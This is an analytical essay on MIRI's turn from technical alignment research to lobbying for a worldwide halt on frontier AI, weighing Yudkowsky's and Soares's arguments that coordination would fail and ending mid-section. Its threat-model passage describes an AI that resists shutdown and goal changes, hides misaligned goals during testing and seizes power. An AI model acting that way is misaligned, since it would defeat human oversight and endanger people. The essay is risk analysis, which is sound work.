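# MIRI's shift from doubting AI governance to seeking an international halt on frontier AI

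## MIRI and the change in its strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. For most of its history, its staff did technical research on how to build AI more capable than people that would still do what its builders wanted. MIRI changed its main priority in 2023, and it now asks governments to agree on a halt, meaning an enforced worldwide stop to progress toward such AI with no fixed end date.

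Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all such tasks. MIRI uses the phrase "smarter-than-human AI" for everything above the human level. Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its builders intend. Frontier AI means the most capable general systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Developers produce these systems in training runs, long computations that use very large numbers of specialised chips to adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs score well.

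### What MIRI announced

MIRI explained the change in January 2024, in a *Mission and Strategy Update* by Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive. Bourgon wrote that MIRI had taken up three objectives during 2023. The first was to make it more likely that the major governments reach "some international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI" until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. The second was communications, mostly in support of this policy goal. The third was research, including alignment work and studies that would help the other two objectives. Policy and communications, he wrote, would "likely" be "a higher priority for MIRI than research going forward". He said MIRI had changed its strategy because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had received its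 warnings better than it expected.

MIRI soon dropped the hedge. In its April 2024 newsletter, Harlan Stewart called public communication and policy change "our new top priority". In May, MIRI said the objective of its communications work was "to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide".

Bourgon dated the change to 2023, but MIRI's newsletter *Announcing* (2026) refers to "our strategy pivot in 2024". Both dates could be right if MIRI made the decision in 2023 and did most of the reorganising in 2024. A member of the communications team, answering Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2024, wrote that making the shift was a large part of why MIRI had looked so quiet that year, and that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". By spring 2026 the staff list clearly reflected the change. Of the 21 people below the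 leadership on MIRI's *Team* page, ten had titles in communications, writing, media or outreach, and four were technical governance researchers, a job that did not exist at MIRI before 2024.

### Five earlier changes of course

MIRI had changed direction several times before, for different kinds of reason.

Its founders called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and they wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that greater intelligence brings greater morality, in which case every year of delay is a waste. Then he looked into how one would actually make such a system friendly to people, and decided that the assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 MIRI turned to what it then called "the Friendly AI problem" and now calls alignment. (It never gave up on the destination. Bourgon's update has a footnote saying that it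 would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence at all.)

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly tried to create a community that could work on the problem. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, which led to the discussion site LessWrong. MIRI helped found and run an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematical research. The new programme, agent foundations, dealt with basic questions about what it means for a reasoning system to pursue a goal. MIRI also ran workshops for researchers from other fields and paid for groups around the world to hold their own. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, became executive director in May 2015, when Luke Muehlhauser left after three years in charge (Krakovna, 2015, *MIRI’s New Executive Director*).

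In 2017, the money going into AI and the speed of its progress made MIRI's leaders more worried that smarter-than-human systems might arrive fairly soon. They started alignment projects that relied much more on engineering, alongside their mathematical research. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years regrouping. It continued its research on a smaller scale, looked for plans with better odds, argued with other alignment researchers in a published series of dialogues, and wrote down how bad it thought the situation was. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote, "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone".

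Governments had no leading role in this strategy. MIRI's outreach in those years was mostly to technical people who might go on to do alignment research.

The leadership changed along with the strategy. MIRI announced in October 2023 that Bourgon, who had long run its daily operations as chief operating officer, had taken over the senior role from Soares, first on trial in February and then formally in June. Soares became president. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, a title that MIRI said reflected the large weight his views already carried in its strategy. The three men disagreed about which technical research was worth doing, so the board gave each a separate budget for it. Soares wrote that he had seen few hopeful paths in recent years, that wider awareness of AI had opened "new social and political possibilities", and that Bourgon was better placed than he was to use them.

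### Why MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone

MIRI sets out its case most fully in MIRI's *The Problem*, a long statement on its website. The argument has five steps.

MIRI first argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Computers have tended to overtake people soon after catching up with them. AlphaGo Zero, for example, took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A developer can sometimes give a system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times the chips, and an AI that is good at AI research would speed up the work on its own successors. MIRI also thinks this could happen soon. When it polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median estimate put AGI nine years away, though the mean was 14.6 years and one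 person said 52.

The second step concerns goals. To finish a long and difficult project, a system has to keep working toward the result when things go wrong. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which has no feelings about chess but still looks for another way to win when one is blocked. Companies want this kind of persistence because it is useful. But almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off or changes its goal, and if the system controls more resources. A sufficiently capable system would therefore tend to resist interference and gather power even if no one had designed it to.

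MIRI then argues that the AI's goals will be the wrong ones. Engineers train a modern AI by rewarding its outward behaviour rather than writing goals into it, and many different internal goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured whatever spread an animal's genes and produced humans who crave sugar and fat. That craving was a decent guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI does not expect testing to resolve this problem, because good behaviour by a system that has no chance of taking over is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had one, and nobody would survive a failure at that point to try again.

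The fourth step is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. People depend on land, energy, air and water that it could put to other uses. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, since they might build a rival system, and a large enough self-replicating industry could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. None of this requires malice, just as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without hating it. To judge whether humans could fight back, MIRI suggests picturing, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal humans. It expects such an opponent to win for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

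If all that is right, it makes no difference who builds superintelligence first. A democracy would lose control of it just as a dictatorship would, and if a careful company stopped voluntarily, careless ones would continue. MIRI therefore concludes that only a worldwide halt would be enough.

The argument depends most on the third step, since persistence in pursuit of a good goal is, as MIRI notes, a good thing. It is also the step a sympathetic reader can most easily reject. One commenter on Bourgon's update argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their lack of success proved little. The commenter added that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the idea, and that from outside the problem looked stuck until it was solved. This is a fair point about how much one can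 infer from slow progress, but it gives no particular reason to expect a breakthrough in alignment before superintelligence arrives.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Many AI researchers put the risk lower. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, said at one point that 10% within twenty years seemed reasonable, and in 2024 that he thought the risk was over 50%. Jan Leike, who was then helping to lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, gave a range of 10% to 90%. MIRI quotes these researchers, who were already alarmed, in support of its position, but most of their estimates are well below its own. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because MIRI's is conditional on governments failing to act and Hinton attached no such condition to his.

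### The governance turn

While MIRI worked on mathematics and code, other people were studying laws, institutions and international agreements as a response to AI risk. The growth of this work from about 2016 is called the "governance turn". Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, defines the wider field of AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction or worse, which leaves open whether engineers or governments do the preventing. People who work on governance ask who may train which systems, what developers must disclose, and how rival states could check on each other. MIRI joined this work late, starting its Technical Governance Team in 2024. The first tasks Stewart listed for the team were mostly responses to what others had already set up: finding the limits of Responsible Scaling Policies, in which AI companies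 promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable, and answering requests for comment from the American standards agency NIST, the European Union and the United Nations. By November 2025 the team had its own proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues worked out an example of how states could carry out a halt.

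### MIRI and the people in it

MIRI's position is easily confused with Yudkowsky's, partly because MIRI has treated one of his articles as its own. His March 2023 article in TIME magazine, which called for shutting down large training runs everywhere, appeared under his name alone. By October MIRI was calling it "our piece", and Bourgon's update refers readers to it for the minimum policy that might work. But views within MIRI differ on technical work. According to a footnote in the update, Yudkowsky and Soares both believe that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human minds and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. The footnote adds that others at MIRI have different levels of hope about technical work. A staff member replying to comments on the update wrote that some colleagues were much more optimistic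 than Soares.

Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI's research manager, disagreed with the new priorities, and the update includes her dissent. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was what MIRI did best. She expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

An essay by Soares, or by Rob Bensinger, who has long worked on MIRI's communications, is evidence only of what its author thinks, as are remarks by less senior staff. In the comments on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, one of these staff members labels an answer the "opinion of an employee" and not the position of MIRI overall. Other texts do represent MIRI's position, including Bourgon's updates and a 2026 statement by the researcher Aaron Scher, which MIRI says Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on its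 behalf. Bourgon's written statement for a US Senate forum, dated 29 November 2023, also belongs in this group, since Stewart later recommended it as the best write-up of MIRI's policy proposals. The statement also shows how recent the change was, because Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, still introduced MIRI to the senators as a group that studies "the technical challenges involved in making smarter-than-human AI systems safe".

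Around 2003 Yudkowsky had rejected a premise, and most of what MIRI did afterwards followed from that. In 2017 its leaders revised their estimate of how soon dangerous systems might arrive, and continued to look for a technical solution by other means. It is less clear whether the 2023 change was in MIRI's premises, its estimates, or only its plan. Bourgon wrote when he announced it that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. He could have written this because MIRI had learned something new about governments, or because it thought as badly of them as before and had run out of alternatives.

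## Why MIRI thought coordination could not stop AGI

MIRI's leaders had a low opinion of governments long before Bourgon announced the new strategy. Yudkowsky gave his reasons in a 2008 book chapter, a September 2021 online discussion and a 2022 post, and Soares gave his in another 2022 post. Neither set out the whole argument in one place, but it is roughly as follows. A ban on AGI has to stop every builder, and new builders would appear within a couple of years of the first. Any delay that politics could plausibly deliver would be too short to solve alignment. Frightened voters might get a national AGI project instead of a ban. Governments have failed at easier problems, and AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, the obvious precedent. The general view that states and companies will not, or cannot, jointly refrain from building dangerous AI is known as coordination pessimism.

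MIRI also had a reason to leave governments alone that was unrelated to their competence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, explained that nobody knew how to build a self-modifying AI with stable and known preferences, so good people would fail as well as bad ones. MIRI was therefore not mainly worried about bad people getting AI first, and Yudkowsky saw research as the main job and stopping bad actors as a lesser one.

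### Why it is not enough to stop most builders

In a chapter on AI for the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large body, such as a country's voters or the world's governments. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because a single defector can ruin it.

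He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes worked, given decades, enormous effort and some luck. He also warned that history books make them look better than they are by leaving out most of the movements that failed. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. He thought people shouldn't start such a campaign unless they were willing to spend their whole lives on it.

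Which strategy suits AI depends on how much damage one bad AI can do. If it can do harm but not cause a global catastrophe, laws are useful because it is enough for most AIs to turn out well. A legislature could require researchers to report how they keep their systems friendly, or punish those whose systems cause damage. But if one AI can kill everyone, and no friendly AI can stop people from building one system after another, safety needs unanimity. Yudkowsky thought humanity would be doomed in that case. He compared building system after system to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs always comes up eventually. He argued that a vote cannot change which of these situations we are in, just as it cannot change the speed of light.

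A calculation shows why he called unanimity impossible. If twenty groups could build a lethal AI and each independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all twenty would hold back would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. With forty groups, it would be about 13%.

Yudkowsky wrote that halting a technology tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy". He preferred a local strategy, which one group could carry out alone. If the first AI past some threshold of intelligence decides everything that follows, one group has to make that AI friendly before anyone else builds one to a lower standard. This would be very hard technically but would not require governments to act. He favoured this plan partly because he thought sharp jumps in AI ability were likely. If no jump came, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs friendly. So even in 2008 he left some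 room for laws, provided AI improved slowly enough.

The calculation assumes that the groups decide independently, and an enforced treaty would change that. If most countries can find a defector and stop it before it finishes, a halt needs a powerful majority rather than unanimity. The argument therefore depends on how soon small groups become able to build AGI and whether anyone would notice them.

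### How fast the ability to build AGI would spread

In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions in an online chat with invited participants, nearly all of them anonymous. When one asked whether technical or social difficulties made him so gloomy, he said the technical ones. Even if a handful of projects coordinated well, he saw no way for them to stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later".

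He described how he thought this would happen. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gets there first. China or France may steal the code and immediately run it at a larger scale. If nobody does, another company catches up in about a year. He could imagine that company being Anthropic and also holding back. Within two years, though, Facebook's AI laboratory has the technology, home hobbyists are getting it, and spy agencies are copying the code from each other. In another version, China and Russia decide not to run their stolen copies, but the French intelligence service gives its copy to three French companies. Everybody dies in both versions, because one actor's restraint does not stop the others.

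Yudkowsky thought that secrets would leak because, if 150 employees know how a system works, some of them will talk about it with outsiders, and any system administrator can copy the files. Researchers also earn status and salaries by publishing. Announcing a result brings everyone else closer to AGI, and describing the method, releasing the code and releasing the finished model each bring them closer still. He described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers are rewarded for using up. He wanted laboratories, especially DeepMind, to let people keep discoveries secret without losing promotions.

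The next year, Yudkowsky repeated the claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He argued that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more actors will be able to. The deadline exists because progressively weaker actors, with less of the world's computing power, gain this ability. If all the powerful actors refrain together, they postpone the deadline but do not remove it. The one exception he allowed was a complete worldwide stop to progress in both computer hardware and software.

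Yudkowsky guessed these numbers rather than deriving them from how quickly earlier advances in AI had spread. They also apply to a world where chips are sold openly and researchers keep publishing. He had good reasons to expect those conditions to continue, but an agreement restricting chips and publications would change how fast advances spread, so one can't conclude from the two-year figure that no agreement would help.

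### What a delay would have to buy

One participant in the 2021 discussion asked whether it was hopeless to try to create enough public fear to make every AGI project hard to run. Yudkowsky asked whether this would delay AGI by three months or two years, and then asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?"

His objection amounts to an inequality. Let L be the lead, meaning the time between the moment when the most careful builder could make AGI and the moment when a careless one could. Let D be the extra time that a law, a treaty or public hostility adds before the careless one arrives. Let N be the time that researchers need to solve alignment once they are close enough to AGI to work on the real problem. The delay can prevent the catastrophe only if

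L + D ≥ N.

The table uses Yudkowsky's upper figure of two years for the lead. The other values are illustrations.

| Lead (L) | Delay (D) | Time needed (N) | L + D | Long enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | none | 20 years | 2 years | No |
| 2 years | 2 years | 20 years | 4 years | No, 16 years short |
| 2 years | 30 years | 20 years | 32 years | Yes |
| 2 years | 30 years | 100 years | 32 years | No, 68 years short |

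If alignment takes twenty years, a two-year delay means that everyone dies in year four instead of year two. The delay must last at least eighteen years, or nineteen years and nine months if the lead is only three months. When N is large, the outcome therefore depends on whether D can last for decades, and the length of the lead, which takes up so much of Yudkowsky's scenario, makes little difference.

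Yudkowsky gave no estimate of N, but in *AGI Ruin* he wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple methods that really work. He also thought humanity would work out the right ideas within a hundred years if it could retry after every failure, but he believed the first serious failure would kill everyone. He wrote that either a deadline with unlimited safe retries or a single attempt with unlimited time would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. L + D ≥ N is therefore necessary for survival but does not guarantee it, because researchers who had thirty years could still get their one attempt wrong.

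A year of delay also helps less if people can't use it. Yudkowsky worried that frightened people would make it impossible to run a project that could use an alignment breakthrough, or would insist on a government project, which he thought "much more hopeless" than DeepMind. If public hostility halved the speed of alignment research, twenty years of work would take forty, so a project with a two-year lead would need a delay of at least thirty-eight years. An anonymous participant replied that fear might have this effect, but surely not with a probability near 100%.

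Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could get a delay of decades. He said he didn't know how to slow the next competitor by more than a couple of years, even in the best case he found plausible. He also said that a handful of major governments could not prevent the catastrophe, but in passing he limited this claim to governments that were not willing "to start nuclear wars over things". He did not say what governments that were willing might achieve.

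A participant then objected that this sounded like a coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he had written fiction about a world that managed to coordinate by shutting down all progress in its computing industry and making powerful computers only at a single hidden base. But he said Earth "was never going to go down that route", and that at any remotely plausible level of coordination, humanity faced a technical problem.

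I think the participant was right about what kind of claim this is. Whether the problem counts as technical depends on how large D can be, which is a political question. Yudkowsky had spent two decades on why alignment is hard, but in this exchange he dismissed the alternative in one sentence about what Earth was never going to do. He may well have been right, but he offered much less support for this claim.

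The inequality also makes short delays look more useless than they are, because nobody knows N. Suppose it is equally likely to be any length of time between zero and a hundred years. Then each extra year adds one percentage point to the chance of having enough time. A two-year delay raises that chance from 2% to 4%, and a thirty-year delay raises it to 32%. Yudkowsky accepted a version of this point. In a preface to the discussion, he wrote that it is still better for the world to end a year later than immediately, and added, "Maybe the horse will sing." (In the old joke, a condemned man gets a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing. A lot can happen in a year, he explains, and the horse might learn.)

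Yudkowsky's view of human enhancement depended on the same assumption about D. In the 2008 chapter, he considered and rejected leaving alignment to people whose intelligence had first been raised by technology, an approach he and Soares now favour. He thought biology would take too long and the wait could be fatal if AI came first, and he feared regulators would not approve the experiments. The objection about time is strong if nobody is holding AI back, but much weaker if D is several decades.

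### Why he did not want to frighten the public

Yudkowsky also worried that a campaign of fear would produce the wrong policy. He imagined officials using the public's alarm to argue that "We must have Our AGI first", so that the AGI would be good and their country would win. He thought this was much more realistic than a few clever people steering a panic exactly where they wanted it. He added that the people proposing such a campaign had no picture of how it would end in victory, and were proposing it because they felt that something had to be done.

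One participant offered human genetic modification as a counterexample, since public disapproval had presumably slowed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that this was not a success for cunning planners, because the public had been hostile from the start, its hostility ruled out good uses of the technology, and some of the science had gone to other countries.

Both of them had a point. If disapproval did slow the research for years, then a long D is at least possible when the public dislikes a technology. But the effect was crude, which mattered to Yudkowsky because he wanted people to be able to run a careful project if a breakthrough came. Someone who wants to stop every project has less reason to mind a crude ban, but would still have to worry that research would move abroad or that a government would hear the warning and decide to race.

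He was also cautious about approaching national security officials. He could see how someone might try to persuade them that stealing and running AGI code was as bad as a full nuclear launch, and how they might then explain this to their foreign counterparts. But he asked anyone planning this to talk to him at length first, because he thought it could easily backfire and wasn't sure that AI researchers should attract more attention from these officials.

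### What COVID suggested about governments

Much of this is speculation about how governments would behave, but Soares drew on a real case. Many people who worried about AI expected a warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI incident that would move governments to act. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (October 2022), he argued that recent events in biology had already provided a similar test.

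Gain-of-function research includes experiments that make viruses more infectious or deadly, in the hope of learning how to prepare for them. In early 2021, Soares was urging people in effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and career, to work on pandemic policy as practice for AI. He told them that if they could not get the world to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, they would not get coordination on AI either.

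Soares thought biology was a far easier case than AI. Public money often pays for the laboratories, and only a few researchers want to do these experiments. With AI, there is enormous commercial pressure against restrictions, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by late 2022, he wrote, a valiant effort to restrict the biology experiments had achieved "approximately nothing". There was no global ban in sight, and the US government was still funding the research.

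He had heard two replies. Some people thought that AI might go well with only modest help from governments, a view he said he didn't really understand. Others said that advisers from effective altruism were too young and too new to pandemic policy, and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for this, but he wanted to know why anyone expected reasonable advisers to have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

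One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Soares seemed to have expected governments to be rational, discovered that they weren't, and concluded that they were hopeless. The commenter pointed to cases in which governments had taken strong or sensible action, sometimes before anything terrible had happened. Governments fixed the Y2K bug and track asteroids, and the United States reacted forcefully to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons under the Nunn-Lugar programme. The commenter thought government responses depended partly on whether a danger threatened the decision-makers personally, how suddenly the harm came, and whether officials already had a response ready.

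Others doubted that anyone had made a valiant effort. A commenter in Britain had found pandemic policy there easy to influence, and asked which campaigns Soares's side had run or which papers it had written. Someone who worked on institutions wrote that activists normally allow six to ten years for a major reform. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropic organisation, had spent eight years and $100 million on a campaign that helped win Medicare the right to negotiate drug prices. If that is the normal pace, we can learn very little from less than two years without a ban on gain-of-function research.

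I think the best short reply to Soares's post came from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. He argued that governments are big and varied, so one can be competent at a hard task and incompetent at an easier one. He suggested keeping perhaps a 10% hope that governments would behave sanely about AGI, especially after warning shots. He wrote that COVID was a single example, but that he would find his own argument much more convincing if people could name cases where governments had done well on something harder.

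Rob Bensinger defended Soares. He took Soares to mean that AGI was a harder problem than any a government had ever solved, including the nuclear threat and Y2K, not that governments never do anything right. Putting much hope in governments would therefore require evidence that reformers could make at least one of them perform better than any government in history. Bensinger thought COVID had been the best available chance to show this, and that the response had fallen short of even the Y2K response. He said people should prefer plans that would still work if governments failed, and should put more of their hope in companies, but he did not say they should give up on governments.

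This argument is better than the one the commenters were attacking, but it relies on COVID less than Soares did. It depends almost entirely on the claim that AGI is harder than anything governments have done, which someone could believe without knowing about gain-of-function research. COVID was also only an indirect test of how officials would react to a disaster caused by AI, and the AI incidents of 2026 are a more direct one.

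Several alignment researchers had hoped that warning shots would change companies. Evan Hubinger wrote that he mainly hoped they would change behaviour at laboratories that already took the risk seriously, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Rohin Shah expected a warning shot to bring more alignment work and make companies more willing to adopt particular safety techniques. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland made quick guesses at the odds. Larsen gave less than a 10% chance of a warning shot, an 80% chance that it would shift effort toward alignment if it came, and a 70% chance that the shift would then be enough, or less than 6% overall. Lifland put the chance of a warning shot much higher, at 75%, but he gave only a 5% chance that a good response, successfully carried out, would turn a doomed world into a flourishing one, and his total came to 0.66%. Someone could therefore expect warning shots to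 have real effects and still agree with Soares's title.

### Why nuclear weapons are a poor precedent

Answering Kokotajlo's question about harder cases requires an example of a technology that governments controlled even though people badly wanted it, and most successful bans are not examples of this. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, recalled that the risk researcher Anders Sandberg had once looked into this and concluded that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern war. Manufacturers had good replacements for CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and few people wanted to clone humans.

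Nuclear weapons are different, because many states had strong reasons to want them. Mau, a commenter, argued that keeping their spread so slow had probably been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. That is the kind of example Kokotajlo was asking for. Another commenter, LawrenceC, agreed that it had been difficult but noted that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. They could apply a lot of pressure because many of those countries depended on one of them for protection.

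Yudkowsky had already considered the comparison with nuclear weapons, in a passage that Bensinger quoted in defence of Soares. He granted that governments might be able to control specialised AI training chips if the supply chain was narrow enough. With nuclear weapons, it had mattered a great deal that not every country can mine uranium, that centrifuges remained difficult to build, and that the great powers had no interest in letting others catch up.

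But nuclear bombs, he wrote, do not pour out gold and then ignite the atmosphere when someone turns the flow up past an unpredictable point. A more powerful AI makes more money for its owner, so even a cautious government has a reason to go a little further every year, with no marked line at which to stop. A country with a hundred warheads knows what it has, but a country with a very profitable AI may not know whether the next version will be more profitable or will kill everyone. Rivals would also be tempted to think they could safely go one step beyond whatever limit the others observed.

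The other difference between AI and nuclear weapons is software. Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material such as enriched uranium or plutonium, however good its design, so governments can control the bomb by controlling the material. With AI, better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given result. Suppose an agreement limits everyone to a thousandth of the computation that AGI would need today, and researchers halve the requirement every year. After ten years the requirement has fallen by a factor of 1,024, and AGI fits under the limit. A limit on hardware alone therefore gives a D of about ten years. With a two-year lead, the total is twelve years, which is eight too few if N is twenty. To get more time, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also stop research on algorithms. This is why the exception in *AGI Ruin* covers both software and hardware.

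Yudkowsky said he would have been more hopeful if AGI stopped producing extra wealth beyond some level of power, depended entirely on hardware, and had a clearly labelled button for destroying the world. Those conditions would have put AGI "somewhere in the realm of nukes", which were also a hard problem.

Some commenters thought that governments would take AI more seriously than a pandemic. LawrenceC listed this among several reasons for hope, since the US government treats AI as a national security issue, particularly with regard to China. Another commenter, quanticle, asked how it would help if the United States released an unfriendly AI first to beat China. In this scenario, which repeats Yudkowsky's fear from 2021, the government's interest in AI causes the problem.

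### Whether to try anyway

Before Yudkowsky published the 2021 discussion, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch reminded him that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't try it. Yudkowsky responded by adding a preface, in which he wrote that at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed like the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He suggested that others who felt the same way consider joining whoever was ahead. His pessimism was about what would happen after the technology had spread further.

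Critch's warning weakens the pessimists' evidence, though it does not show that coordination would succeed. How much delay is possible depends partly on how many people work for it, so when few have tried, the lack of results is weak evidence about what a serious attempt could do. Yudkowsky's reply also shows that his position was narrower than it first looks, since he had some hope for agreement among three or four laboratories and almost none for a world with twenty.

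The most substantial reply came in June 2022 from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agreed that not building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, and that it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he had thought humanity was about as likely as not to rise to a challenge like this, but COVID had lowered his confidence.

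But Christiano disagreed about N. He wrote that society had put very little effort into alignment, so nobody really knew how hard it was, and MIRI's failures were weak evidence. He also expected AI systems to speed up alignment research considerably before they became catastrophically dangerous. If they doubled its pace, work that would have taken twenty years would take ten, and an eight-year delay on top of a two-year lead would be enough.

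Christiano's main objection was to Yudkowsky's preference for a pivotal act over government action. Yudkowsky hoped someone would use an aligned AI to take a single action that stopped anyone else from building a dangerous one, for instance by restricting powerful computers. Christiano pointed out that governments could impose the same restriction through ordinary politics. He thought this would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival. He argued that preferring the pivotal act required extreme confidence about the details of politics, and he saw no sign that Yudkowsky knew enough about government to have it.

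This objection holds even if every pessimistic claim about governments is true. Suppose a political halt has a 5% chance of success and the technical plan has a 1% chance. The halt would probably fail, but it would still be the better choice. Bourgon made much the same comparison a year and a half later, when he explained why MIRI was turning to policy.

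## The technical plan MIRI preferred, and its failure

The pivotal act Christiano objected to was one step in a longer plan that depended on one careful team building an AGI it could control.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) contains an early version of the plan. Three outsiders, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser what MIRI was doing and why. Yudkowsky answered that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem and probably never would, "so our mission: just go do it". He doubted that MIRI could find an AGI project thirty years later and hand it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders would have to design for safety from the start, though they did not have to work "in MIRI's basement". MIRI then had in mind a Friendly AI that would pursue humanity's good on its own authority, but by 2017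 it wanted the first AGI to do much less.

### Working backward from a good future

MIRI (2017) explained the later version in its fundraiser, under the heading "Strategic background". MIRI started from the outcome it wanted, asked what would most likely lead to it, and kept working backward until it reached something people could do now.

MIRI wanted humanity to work out the best possible long-run future and bring it about. It thought nobody could yet say much about what this future would look like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one version would make catastrophic mistakes. People would therefore need a stable period to improve their judgement and solve the harder forms of alignment.

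They could not have one during the acute risk period, when some actor could destroy the world with AI and nothing would reliably prevent it. MIRI thought that ending this period would take a new technology, and it expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end it. Developers would therefore have to use the AGI itself, giving it a small set of science and engineering tasks that were just enough to end the danger.

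MIRI called this system a "minimal aligned AGI". The developers should leave out any ability the tasks do not require, because each one is another thing to align. The system should also fail safely if it turns out much smarter than they intended. Some readers thought MIRI was recommending minimal safety work, and Bensinger corrected them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*.

Only a project with a large lead could spend enough time on safety. Its developers would also have to know what problem each part of the system was solving, and why the parts were safe together. MIRI expected that most kinds of AGI could not be aligned after they were built, except with years of delay, so leading researchers would have to choose more understandable designs early on. To help them do this, MIRI studied gaps in existing theories of reasoning and decision-making, and hoped to pass what it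 learned to the leading developers.

Bensinger also told people who had read the list as MIRI's plan to build AGI that it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. This is little evidence of how likely things were to go well, since even the most likely route to a rare outcome can be very unlikely. None of the steps required governments to agree to anything, although MIRI acknowledged that the successful project might be multinational.

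### The pivotal act

*Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained many of his ideas about alignment, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is strict because researchers are tempted to call almost any useful work relevant to saving the world. Curing cancer does not qualify, nor does raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, however desirable that would be.

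Yudkowsky's best-known example, quoted in a reference wiki's entry *Pivotal act*, is to build self-replicating nanosystems and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. In the Arbital entry's example, an AGI that knows very little about human minds designs a brain scanner, which its operators use to copy fifty researchers into software that runs 10,000 times faster than a living brain. The copies still have to solve alignment and might fail, but they can work much faster than their competitors.

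Each example would change one term in the inequality from the previous section, L + D ≥ N, which requires the lead plus the delay to cover the time alignment research needs. Melting the GPUs would increase the delay, and copying the researchers would shorten the time needed. At 10,000 times normal speed, the copies would finish twenty years of work in about seventeen and a half hours, so even a three-month lead would be plenty.

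This appealed strongly to someone with Yudkowsky's opinion of governments. A pivotal act requires only one team to succeed, while a treaty requires every state that could build AGI to consent or at least comply. Arbital lists a world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as only a "borderline" pivotal act, alongside a gene therapy that would bring everyone up to an IQ of 120.

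The team would still have had to govern how others used AGI. In a 2017 document, Yudkowsky wrote that the first AGI of this kind would be too limited to defend anyone against a true superintelligence. Its operators would have to keep watching other AGI projects and would hold a veto over anything anyone did with AGI. Without consulting the states, they would be doing much of the monitoring and enforcement that states would do under a treaty.

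### What the team would have to be like

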